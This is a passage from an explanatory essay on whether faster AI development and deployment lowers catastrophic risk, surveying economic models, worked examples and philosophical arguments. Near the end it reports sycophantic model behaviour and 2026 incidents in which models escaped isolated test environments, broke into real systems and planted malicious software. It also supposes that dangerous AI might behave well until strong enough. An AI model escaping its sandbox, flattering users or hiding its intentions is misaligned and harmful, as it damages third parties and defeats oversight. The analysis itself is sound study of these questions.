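where g is the growth rate of technology and γ is the curvature of utility, the same number that decides how much risk is acceptable in Jones's models. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if γ is above 1. So the feature that makes Jones's society refuse most gambles with extinction, that extra wealth soon stops adding much to well-being, is also what makes growth safe here. People with enough to consume would rather buy safety.

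Policy strengthens the case for speed in two ways. Faster growth brings forward the time when society is rich enough to be careful, and the prospect of a better future makes it worth taking more care now.

In the paper's simulation, with growth of 2% a year, γ at 1.5 and a present hazard rate of 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 65% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever. A sudden jump equal to ten years of progress would raise this by about 0.7 percentage points. The hazard rate begins to fall roughly 25 years from now, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the parameters partly to produce that timing, so the date is not a prediction. In the long run the rate falls by only 0.4% a year, so halving it takes more than 170 years. A dangerous period of months or a few years would end long before rising wealth did much to lower the hazard rate.

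This argument assumes that whoever is in charge will act sensibly. When Aschenbrenner presented an early draft in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (2019), the researcher Carl Shulman raised a strong objection, that rivalry rather than wealth drives risky choices. Countries rich enough to live very well without nuclear weapons keep them because other countries do. Growiec and Prettner add that if AI systems make the main decisions and their values become fixed before anyone recognises the danger, nobody may act on it, however rich the world has become.

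Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or overturn their result, though they think the policy failure would have to be severe and lasting. They also say they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies, since in this part of the paper growth lowers risk largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. Their paper therefore offers little support for speeding up AI without regulating it.

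### When the steps are dangerous

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also study step hazard, which they call transition risk. They let the hazard rate rise with the speed of progress, in proportion to Ȧ^ζ. If policy is fixed, the effect of going faster then depends on ζ:

- Below 1, going faster lowers the total, because two experiments at once are less dangerous than two in a row.
- At exactly 1, speed makes no difference. Each experiment is a turn of Russian roulette, and the risk is the same however long the players pause between turns.
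- Above 1, going faster raises the total. Experiments are more dangerous when people crowd them together.

Stopping for good is the safest course of all under pure transition risk, since it avoids every later experiment.

A sensible planner responds to more dangerous progress by taking more care, which makes speed look better. Once society has begun to make sacrifices for safety, a slight, brief acceleration lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). With β and γ both at 2, the limit is 3 instead of 1. But the authors warn that their formula favors speed here because it lets one safety measure cover any number of experiments. That is realistic for testing wastewater for new viruses, but not for protective equipment, which every laboratory needs for itself. Safety testing of AI models seems closer to the equipment, at least when each new model needs its own evaluation.

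The newest version of the paper puts more weight on finding the right speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. A passage from the new version, reproduced in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), explains why faster growth may stop reducing risk above some speed. If experiments are more dangerous when crowded together, going faster reduces state risk but raises transition risk, and total risk is lowest at the speed where the two effects balance. That speed is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

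In an invented example, a crossing carries a state hazard of 0.5% a month and a total step hazard of 0.5 divided by the number of months it takes. The chance of catastrophe is lowest, at 9.5%, when the crossing takes 10 months and each source contributes a cumulative hazard of 0.05. It rises to 11.8% if the crossing takes either five months or 20. 2PM, which writes for business executives, tells them that risk "is outrun", although it quotes a passage in which going too fast can be as dangerous as going too slowly.

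### Three ways to cross a valley

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly compare moving faster and slower along a path. An AI developer can also stop before the dangerous part and work on safety there. A hypothetical example shows how much difference stopping makes.

Suppose a dangerous period takes 10 months to cross at full speed and has a hazard rate of 1% a month, all of it state hazard, with no danger before or after. A developer can start crossing immediately at full speed, start immediately at half speed, or wait 10 months and then cross at full speed. In one version of the example, no mitigation is possible. In the other, safety work begins immediately under all three plans and halves the period's hazard rate at the end of every fifth month.

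| Plan | Chance of catastrophe if no mitigation is possible | Chance if safety work halves the hazard every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| Cross at once | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Cross at half speed | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Wait 10 months, then cross | 9.5% | 1.9% |

The figures in the last column come from adding up five-month blocks. A developer who crosses at once spends five months at 1% and five at 0.5%, so H is 0.075. A developer who crosses at half speed goes through two more blocks, at 0.25% and 0.125%, so H is about 0.094. A developer who waits goes through only those last two blocks, so H is about 0.019.

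Moving slowly through the valley is the worst plan in both columns. Waiting at the edge achieves nothing if mitigation is impossible, but it is by far the best plan if safety work succeeds. "Slowing down" can mean either plan, but the reasons for crossing the valley quickly do little to settle whether to enter it today or next year.

The advantage of waiting depends on two conditions. First, the edge has to be fairly safe. If safety work succeeds, waiting is better as long as the hazard rate at the edge is below about 0.56% a month. If mitigation is impossible, any danger at the edge makes waiting worse than crossing at once. For example, waiting at a hazard rate of 0.1% a month raises the total risk from 9.5% to 10.4%.

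Second, people must be able to do the safety work from outside the valley. If they can learn how to reduce the hazard only by dealing with it inside, then after 10 months at the edge they would know no more and would face the same 7.2% risk as a developer who crossed at once.

The result for half speed also depends on the danger being spread evenly across the valley. If all of it instead falls in the second half, at 2% a month, then with the same safety work, crossing at once carries a 4.9% chance of catastrophe and crossing at half speed 3.7%, because the slower developer reaches the dangerous stretch with better protection. The safe first half in effect makes the edge longer. With no mitigation, half speed still doubles H, and the chances are again 9.5% for crossing at once and 18.1% for crossing at half speed.

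### Finding the edge

A developer who wants to wait before entering the dangerous period has to know where it begins. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's argument, a commenter asks what follows if humanity is still far to the left on the curve, where risk is low. The commenter also suspects that rushing through stops making sense if the peak is high enough. In the simplest model, a faster crossing lowers the total risk however high the peak is, because it shortens the time spent there too. But the commenter is right that hurrying through the low part gains very little. Skipping a year at a hazard rate of 0.1% removes only 0.001 from the total, so even slightly useful safety work would be worth more.

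In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, whether a pause lowers the imaginary company's risk depends on when it begins. Suppose again that safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the very start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the early model is not very dangerous. The company's computing power keeps growing during the pause, so it later passes through the more dangerous levels faster, which reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.201. Overall, the chance of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that begins after about month 13 raises the chance of catastrophe, because the company then spends the pause with a much more dangerous model in use.

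That benefit disappears if a sudden rush after the pause makes each step more dangerous. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause can backfire, and the AI Futures Project has a similar worry about computing power left idle under an international agreement. The calculation assumes that moving faster doesn't make each step more dangerous.

For many AI harms, it is unclear whether the dangerous period has already begun. If the only dangerous model is sitting unreleased in one laboratory, people outside face roughly the same dangers as before. At the 0.1% a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner use for all existential risk today, a 10-month wait would add less than 0.1 percentage points of risk. If criminals can already do much the same damage with public models, the state hazard has begun, and withholding one more model is closer to crossing the dangerous period slowly than to waiting outside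 it. The answer can also differ between harms, since a model might add little to what hackers can already do but a great deal to what a would-be bioterrorist can do.

A safe stopping point before the dangerous period may not stay safe. The forum post *Safe Stasis Fallacy* argues that society would keep changing even if technology did not, so the risks of waiting need to be compared with the risks of going ahead. It doesn't assume that waiting is more dangerous.

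### If the far side is no safer

The example also assumed that the danger ends after 10 months. Suppose instead it only halves, to 0.5% a month, and stays there. The chance of catastrophe over the first five years is then 30% for crossing at once, 33% for crossing at half speed, and 26% for waiting 10 months first. Waiting now helps even though no mitigation is possible, because people spend 10 more of the 60 months in the safe place.

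If the dangerous period never ends, moving through it faster doesn't lower the risk. With a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, the chance of catastrophe within five years is 45% at any speed. Waiting safely for 10 months before entering lowers it to 39%. Catastrophe eventually happens under all of these plans, so they are equally bad in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's terms. But waiting still gives the people living through them more time, because they can expect an average of 100 months after entering, in addition to the 10 months they wait.

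Trammell and Aschenbrenner make a similar point about their own model. When γ is below 1, the hazard rate never falls to zero, and faster growth can bring catastrophe sooner by moving the world out of a low-technology state in which it might have survived much longer. Their argument that speed can't hurt when catastrophe is inevitable therefore holds only for someone who doesn't care when it happens.

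Many writers believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will end if people survive it, but this is disputed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note the philosopher David Thorstad's complaint that the idea has had little serious defence, and they offer their Kuznets curve as a defence. If the danger stays high instead, surviving any single threat is worth less, because others will follow. *High risk, low reward* argues on related grounds that high levels of existential risk greatly reduce the value of lowering it.

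With AI, the end of one dangerous period may well be the start of another. Models that can repair nearly all software flaws would end the danger from hacking, but they might also be able to help design a biological virus. Hurrying through the first period would then bring the second forward, perhaps before vaccines and laboratory controls were ready. To justify hurrying, a developer needs some evidence about what comes next, such as an existing defence that the new capability would put into use.

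## Does deployment reveal harms that testing cannot?

Some harms of AI may appear only once many people are using it. A laboratory can check whether a model will explain how to make a poison, but it can hardly check what ten years of AI homework help would do to schoolchildren. If people can discover a harm only through use, delaying release teaches them nothing about it, and they will face the same harm whenever they release the system. Releasing it earlier would reveal the harm sooner. This is premise 5 of the argument for speed, and Gans uses a short economic model to set out when it justifies faster deployment.

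Gans distinguishes between learning about harms only through real-world use ("learning by doing") and learning about them through testing and research, without wide use ("lab learning"). Lab learning works well when a product behaves much the same way outside the lab, as drugs and building materials usually do, but less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. A short trial might show that AI writing tools make students harder to assess and less motivated, but miss the new ways of learning that would develop over several years. A trial can also miss harms, since a social media algorithm may look harmless in testing and still change public life once everybody uses it.

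### Adopting AI to find out whether it is harmful

In each of the two periods in Gans's model, a planner acting for society chooses how widely to adopt AI, from x = 0 (nobody uses it) to x = 1 (full adoption). Full adoption brings a benefit b in each period. With probability μ, AI is harmful and also does damage d, which is larger than b, so nobody would adopt AI they knew to be harmful. Half adoption brings half the benefit and half the damage. The planner multiplies second-period results by a discount factor δ, a little below 1, because later gains count for less.

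If AI is harmful, the planner discovers this by the end of the first period with probability x₁, the share of full adoption in that period. Full adoption always reveals the harm, half adoption reveals it half the time, and without adoption the planner learns nothing. If no harm appears, the planner becomes more optimistic, and the probability of harm falls from μ to

μ(1 − x₁) / (μ(1 − x₁) + 1 − μ)

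Suppose that the benefit is b = 1, the damage is d = 4, and δ = 0.9. A planner who could not learn would adopt AI only if the benefit exceeded the expected damage, b > μd, so only if the risk of harm μ was below 0.25.

A planner who learns by doing, and who can withdraw AI if it proves harmful, should accept more risk than that. Full adoption in the first period is worth b − μd on average, and it also settles the question. With probability μ, the planner finds the harm, withdraws AI and gets nothing in the second period. With probability 1 − μ, there is no harm to find, and the planner gets b again. Full adoption is therefore worthwhile if

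b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

which rearranges to

μ < (1 + δ)b / (d + δb)

or about 0.39. (Gans's January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would put the threshold at 0.61, but the proof in the same draft leads to a plus.)

At a risk of 0.3, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period and gains 0.63 in the second. The planner in effect accepts this first-period loss to run a very large test. Partial adoption is never best here, because a small amount reveals too little to change the second-period decision, and beyond that point each further increase in adoption adds as much value as the one before.

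Learning changes the decision only when the risk is between 0.25 and 0.39. Below that range, the planner would adopt AI fully anyway, and above it, the test is not worth running.

### When nobody can withdraw it

Suppose instead that adoption is irreversible, so that whatever share of society adopts AI in the first period must keep it in the second. Discovering a harm still has some value, because the planner can stop AI from spreading further, but the damage already under way continues. The best first-period adoption is then

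x₁ = 1/2 + (b − μd) / (2δμ(d − b))

or full adoption if this comes to more than 1. (The formula follows from the planner's problem as the draft states it. The draft's printed solution contains another slip.)

With the same numbers, full adoption is best only up to a risk of about 0.15. At a risk of 0.2, the planner should adopt AI in only 69% of society, although a planner who could not learn would adopt it everywhere. The planner gives up some benefit now to keep about a third of society free of AI in case it turns out to be harmful. At risks between 0.25 and about 0.29, the planner should still adopt AI in 40% to 50% of society, while a planner who could not learn would not adopt it at all. Above that range, the planner should not adopt AI either.

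At a risk of 0.3, the planner should adopt AI everywhere if they can withdraw it, and nowhere otherwise.

Gans sums up the effect of learning in a table of four cases. The table compares first-period adoption with what the planner would choose if learning were impossible. A planner is optimistic if they would adopt AI even without the chance to learn, which in this example means a risk below 0.25.

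| | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by doing | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

In both columns, "faster" applies to a pessimistic planner only up to a point, because a planner who is pessimistic enough won't adopt AI at all. The version that Gans published in 2025 keeps the general conclusion about learning by doing.

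### How good do the tests have to be?

The table treats the two kinds of learning as if a planner had one or the other. A real developer can usually choose between testing a system for longer and releasing it to see what happens, and a small extension of the example shows how good the tests have to be. Let q be the probability that one period of testing would find the harm if it exists. At a risk of 0.3, testing first and adopting AI only if the tests find nothing is worth

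0.9 × (0.9q − 0.2)

If the planner can withdraw AI after adopting it, adopting it at once is worth 0.43. Testing first is better only if q is above about 0.75, so mediocre tests are a poor reason to delay when adoption is reversible. If the planner can't withdraw AI, adopting it at once isn't worthwhile at this risk. Testing first is worthwhile once q exceeds 0.22, so even fairly weak tests justify waiting.

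A release may therefore teach people far more than a laboratory could and still be a bad way to learn, if they can't act on what they learn. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain summary of Gans's article, says that the case for a pause depends on learning something during it, and that if this is impossible, the remaining option is to push forward "unless you are really worried". In the example, being really worried starts at a risk of 39% if adoption is reversible and 29% if it isn't.

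### "We can't mitigate it, so go faster"

Gans also asks how learning interacts with measures that would limit the damage if AI proved harmful, all of which lower d in the model. These include better social security for people who lose their jobs, stronger cybersecurity, and a library of historical records with time stamps that nobody can alter, which would help expose AI forgeries.

When adoption is reversible, learning by doing adds

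δμ(d − b)

to the value of each unit of first-period adoption, so the bonus from learning shrinks as the damage does. At a risk of 0.3, halving d from 4 to 2 cuts it from 0.81 to 0.27. Gans concludes that mitigating harm and speeding up adoption in order to learn are substitutes. A society that can limit a harm has less need to discover it quickly, and a society that can't limit it has more.

This is the closest the economic literature comes to a formal argument that people should go faster because they cannot mitigate a harm. It is weaker than it sounds, because greater damage also reduces the value of adoption, and that effect is larger. The table gives the highest risk at which full adoption is worthwhile, with b and δ unchanged.

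| Damage if AI is harmful (d) | No way of learning | Learning by doing, reversible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 66% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 17% |
| 100 | 1% | 1.9% |

Learning raises the acceptable risk by a larger factor when the damage is greater, but in this example the factor never quite reaches two. A planner facing a harm that nobody can reduce should still be much more cautious than one facing a mild harm.

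The argument also assumes that people can withdraw the system once they see the harm, and that there is a second period in which to do so. Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a society can suffer and then respond to, whereas extinction would leave nobody to learn from it.

Finally, people need an alternative if a technology turns out to be unsafe. Gans recalls that military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear reactor designs, and that the industry then struggled to switch to others that might have been safer. If nearly all AI developers build on one type of system and it proves harmful, regulators may learn this when no alternative is ready. Gans therefore suggests public funding for types of AI that the market neglects.

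### A small release may be enough

In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm is proportional to use, so a release to 5% of users has a 5% chance of revealing it. This assumption strongly favours wide adoption. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) instead assumes that each additional user adds less information than the one before.

Their assumption can reverse the advice. Suppose, in the running example, that the risk of harm is 50% and that a release to 5% of users would reveal the harm nine times out of ten. Full adoption loses 0.55 on average, even if the planner can withdraw AI later. Releasing it to 5% first, and to everyone else only if no harm appears, gains 0.27. If the first users can never give it up, starting small still gains 0.20, because few people are stuck with it. A small release therefore reveals much of what full deployment would,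 while exposing far fewer people to harm.

In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for a general audience, Gans (2024) similarly recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find harms while they can still limit the damage.

In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, unregulated developers release risky systems to too many people because they bear little of the harm to others and are more optimistic about that harm than society is. Taxing them for the damage doesn't solve the problem, since an optimistic developer doesn't expect to pay much. The best policy has two stages. The regulator first either permits release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it uses the results to decide whether to permit wider release or order withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues count Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as such a test.

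Small releases reveal much less about harms that depend on scale. A few thousand users can't show what AI will do to an election or to the market for office jobs, so the case for learning through wide adoption is strongest for such harms. But they are often the hardest to undo. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that students are learning less.

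### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman, whose model Gans was answering, recommend slow adoption. In their model, people learn about the danger over time, regardless of how many of them use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification by arguing that people can gradually recognise many kinds of misuse without widespread adoption.

The economy consists of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. There may be a disaster ahead, meaning that the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without one makes people more confident that it will never come. A sector should switch once

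the gain this year > the chance of disaster this year × the chance of being stuck × the loss if stuck

In their worked example, the probability of a future disaster starts at 20%. If one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors using the technology then cannot stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a future disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40. The least dangerous sectors adopt the technology first and the most dangerous last, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

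Faster progress in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The damage it can do grows with its abilities, so faster progress makes a disaster worse. And when most of the benefit lies far in the future, starting a few years late gives up relatively little of it. This result applies only when the damage in a sector would exceed what the technology produces there. For milder harms, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

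The dates depend heavily on the assumption that a disaster takes an average of 20 years to become apparent. If the average were two years and everything else stayed the same, full adoption at the lower growth rate would take about 12 years instead of 40. AI harms would justify a far shorter wait than the published figures if they surface within months, but a long one if they build up over a generation.

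Some of the knowledge gained by waiting comes from other people's use of AI. Gans points out that one country can learn from AI adoption in another, which gives each country a reason to let others go first. A cautious country may therefore learn a great deal by waiting, but only while others are adopting AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption may help people learn, and say that this could justify experiments in a few sectors. They also note that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation is able to prevent misuse. This is compatible with Gans's result, although the two look opposed. In both models, making a technology less harmful strengthens the overall case for adopting it. In Gans's model, it weakens only the extra reason to adopt the technology early in order to learn.

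### A speed limit that moves

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo model a firm that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The firm learns more as the scale grows and as time passes. Both are needed to discover some facts, such as a side effect that becomes visible only after enough people have used the technology for long enough. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly a lot more.

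Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which is a ceiling on the scale of the technology that can rise over time. The firm may choose any scale up to the ceiling and pays no special tax. In each period, the regulator sets the ceiling at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, given what it has learned so far. For example, it might let a company offer a new model to 1% of its customers in the first month. If monitoring found no serious problems, the limit could rise to 10% in the second month. Otherwise, it would stay at 1%.

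Their first theorem is that no other rule offers a better guarantee in the worst case. Whatever the firm privately knows, and however much it likes risk, society does at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself. A firm that goes up to the ceiling does what the regulator would have done, and one that stops short has a reason, such as bad news or the prospect of learning more soon. Since the firm is keener on risk than society is, a reason that is good enough for the firm is good enough for society too. No rule can guarantee more, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then the regulator can't improve on its own best plan.

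The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to the rule. A regulator may announce a strict policy and later prefer to change it, and a firm that expects the change will act accordingly. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best guarantee against both unknown information and unknown preferences while never giving the regulator a reason to replace it. The proof assumes that the technology has finitely many possible scales.

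Both theorems apply directly to harms that cannot be mitigated, because in the basic model a technology is good or bad from the start and only people's knowledge of it changes. If a harmful technology can become safe with time, the best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, but the regulator recalculates it to allow for that chance.

The theorems don't determine how high a regulator should set the limit. If people learn mostly from use and very little from waiting, the right limit might be high from the start. Koh and Sanguanmoo think, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. They also leave open how a regulator would monitor and enforce a limit. Their result is best read as support for expanding deployment in steps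 that depend on what people have learned, with the pace still to be determined from evidence.

### What AI companies have learned from releases

AI companies have used the learning argument for years to justify releasing their models gradually to the public. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepts that the risks are real and says the only way to address them properly is to "ship product and learn".

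OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" if AI progresses steadily. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, or AGI, to arrive in one sudden jump. In that case, developers would learn little about it from weaker systems, and the best preparation would be to treat those systems with more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI gives this as the reason it at first held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It now expects steady progress, and thinks the best way to make the next system safe is to study how people use the current one.

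Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputes that history. According to The Decoder, he replied that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, which was already the gradual approach that the company now presents as a change of mind. The staged release combined caution and learning, which OpenAI's account makes sound like opposites.

OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o is good evidence that tests can miss a harm. The company found that the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that its tests before release had generally looked good, and that the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Their approval is a problem for anyone who relies on small releases, because a flattering model is likely to please the people testing it. OpenAI could at least undo the mistake. In a passage that Willison (2025)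 quotes, the company says that it changed the model's instructions on a Sunday night and began a full return to the previous version on Monday.

But the same passage weakens the claim that only deployment could have revealed the problem. Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Willison thinks the biggest mistake was giving more weight to automated tests and user trials than to the testers' judgment.

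OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a stronger case. The company let some of its staff use a model that could work alone for very long periods, and the model misbehaved in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. Real use by a small group inside the company was enough to reveal what the tests had missed, without exposing the public. This small-scale learning by doing also improved later lab learning.

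Companies have been less willing to learn about the most dangerous abilities through release. OpenAI says it may give riskier models only to trusted users, or release tools that a model has produced but not the model itself. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. The company slowed Astra's development, expanded its testing, and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. If a model can break out of a test and damage systems elsewhere, even internal testing may do harm that the developer can't undo.

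## If failure is certain, is an early failure a smaller one?

An early failure might be better than a late one even if nobody learned anything from it, because the system that failed was weaker. This is premise 6 of the argument for speed. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne give the reasoning for it in *AI Safety*, although they use it against safety measures rather than slow deployment.

They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would take her higher but wouldn't prevent the fall. Falling from four feet would break a few bones, while falling from much higher could kill her, so the bystander should refuse. The three philosophers think that safety measures for AI can work like the chalk, and their argument has four premises:

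1. AI will fail at some point, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful people expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse they should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People shouldn't do something that they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people shouldn't take those safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to precautions such as sterilising a scalpel or locking a door, which don't make later dangers worse.

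The argument only requires later failures to be worse on average. The ground below the climber may have spikes in some places and pillows in others, so a particular high fall may do less harm than a low one. Similarly, a more powerful AI might help people build better defences.

### If failure is likely but not certain

The philosophers call this version non-deterministic, but it still treats failure as certain. Suppose instead that a safety measure might prevent the failure. Without the measure, a failure is certain and kills 10,000 people. With it, any failure comes later and kills 50,000. The measure is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of failure below 20%, since 20% of 50,000 is 10,000.

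Most safety measures lower the chance of failure in any given year, and their effect depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose a safety measure cuts the chance of failure from 50% a year to 25%. Suppose also that a failure this year would kill 10,000 people, and that the toll rises by 20% for each year the failure is delayed. The table counts only the first failure.

| How long the danger lasts | Expected deaths without the measure | Expected deaths with it |
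|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 9,800 | 6,800 |
| 6 years | 11,900 | 11,700 |
| 10 years | 12,400 | 16,300 |
| Forever | 12,500 | 25,000 |

On average, the measure saves lives if the danger ends within six years and causes more deaths if it lasts seven or more. Certain failure is the extreme case, in which the danger never ends.

The result also depends on what people do after the first failure. An early failure is better than a late one only if it leads people to stop, or at least to change how they go on. A climber who falls stops climbing, but if AI developers carried on exactly as before after every failure, the later failures would count too. Expected deaths over 10 years would then be about 130,000 without the measure and 65,000 with it, so the measure would be clearly worthwhile.

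### Three replies

Optimists deny that failure is certain. The philosophers answer that making disasters rarer isn't enough, because it only postpones the next one until AI is more powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, and they see three obstacles to that. The first, "bottlenecking", is that every safeguard relies on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or an off switch, which limits its reliability. The second, the "perfection barrier", is that each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, like hitting ever smaller rings on a dartboard, whereas doing damage takes no precision. The third, "equilibrium fluctuation", is that even if AI strengthened defences as fast as threats, the balance between them would fluctuate, and a moment when threats got ahead could be disastrous if it came once AI was more powerful.

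These obstacles make perfect safety look unattainable, but they don't make failure certain within any period that matters to a release decision. If bottlenecks kept the chance of failure at 1% a year, failure would come eventually, but the cumulative chance would take 69 years to reach 50%. If the chance started at 10% a year and halved every year, AI would have an 81% chance of never failing. Optimists can therefore make their case without perfect safety, but they need evidence that the risk will keep falling while AI becomes more powerful, and little such evidence exists.

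Several imperfect safeguards can also be far better than one. If three safeguards each miss one failure in ten, and their misses are unrelated, all three together miss one in a thousand. But *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) points out that quite different safety techniques may share the same weaknesses, so their misses may be related and a single problem could defeat them all.

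Another reply is to limit the damage of a failure, which is all the philosophers mean by "mitigation". They object that such steps run into the same bottlenecks, and that damage is harder to undo than to cause, just as cancelling a stone's ripples in a pond is harder than throwing the stone. Mitigation may also make the timing of failures more variable. If damage grows steeply, the late failures then add more harm than the early ones save.

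But the philosophers concede that handles fixed to the rock could be a great idea even though the climber would go higher, because they would make a fall less likely and give her something to grab if she slipped. Many real safeguards seem closer to handles than to chalk. Strict limits on which computers an AI system can reach, for example, make an accident less likely and reduce the damage if one happens. They also concede that if damage has a maximum, their argument works only up to that point. Once a system could kill everyone, postponing its failure might give people more years to live, although the philosophers add that there may be fates worse than extinction.

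The last group, whom the philosophers call holists, object to judging a measure by the first failure alone. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first successful attack larger, but is obviously still right. The philosophers reply that with AI the later disasters are not certain. Losing the village might also prompt people to protect the town, and an AI industry that looks safe might attract more money and reach the final disaster sooner. They grant that such cases are complicated, so their argument is not a general case against safety measures.

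Some holists say that a serious failure teaches more than a minor one. A climber who breaks an ankle is more likely to change her ways than one who stumbles. The philosophers answer that if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every climb. This answer is weak because holists claim that the first fall changes the later climbs. The philosophers admit that they have no decisive argument against someone who thinks that only a severe first failure would end the climbing for good. This possibility also weakens the case for speed, because the earliest failures may be too mild to change anything.

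### Accidents as warnings

*Philosophical Studies* published *AI Safety* in 2025, and direct replies have mostly been informal. One commenter on a LessWrong post of Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne's abstract objected that the main safety proposal is to pause or halt AI development. The commenter called chalk a poor analogy for this, because a climber who stops at four feet isn't getting any higher.

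The objection matters for deployment speed because development may or may not stop during a delay. If it stops, waiting doesn't make the eventual failure any larger. But if a company keeps building stronger systems and only postpones their release, the first system the public gets will be more powerful, and premise 6 applies with some force. Sterri and Skjelbred make a similar point in *Automation and Its Discontents* about a ban on deployment alone. Research would continue during the ban, and a sudden release afterward would arguably be more dangerous than gradual deployment with testing along the way.

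Their paper mainly responds to a sequel to *AI Survival Stories*. In the original, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive powerful AI. One is a worldwide ban on developing systems powerful enough to destroy humanity. The sequel recommends using accidents, when they happen, to win support for such a ban. Preventing small accidents could then be harmful, because it would leave the public complacent.

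Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies that profit from AI could describe a small accident as a technical glitch, while a very large one might come too late. The most dangerous systems might give no warning, if they behaved well until they were strong enough that they no longer needed to. People who had done nothing to prevent an accident would have little credibility when they called for action afterwards.

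Their own alternative has a similar weakness. They suggest allowing rapid automation so that workers who lose their jobs will demand a ban on advanced AI. They accept that this could instead produce authoritarian governments, which would make a ban harder to agree on.

Early failures are a reason to deploy faster only if people can survive them, notice them and act on them. In 2026, several AI companies had failures that tested these three conditions.

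### The test incidents of 2026

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

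These failures were easily survivable. In the case that worried Anthropic most, its model Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public library. The library removed it within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. In another case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. Such break-ins are serious for the victims, but far less serious than the 10,000 deaths that count as a failure in the philosophers' argument.

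People were much worse at noticing them. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its July announcement had not detected anything. Anthropic had missed one incident for seven months and others since April, and might have continued to miss them if OpenAI had said nothing. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for more incidents and found no others as serious.

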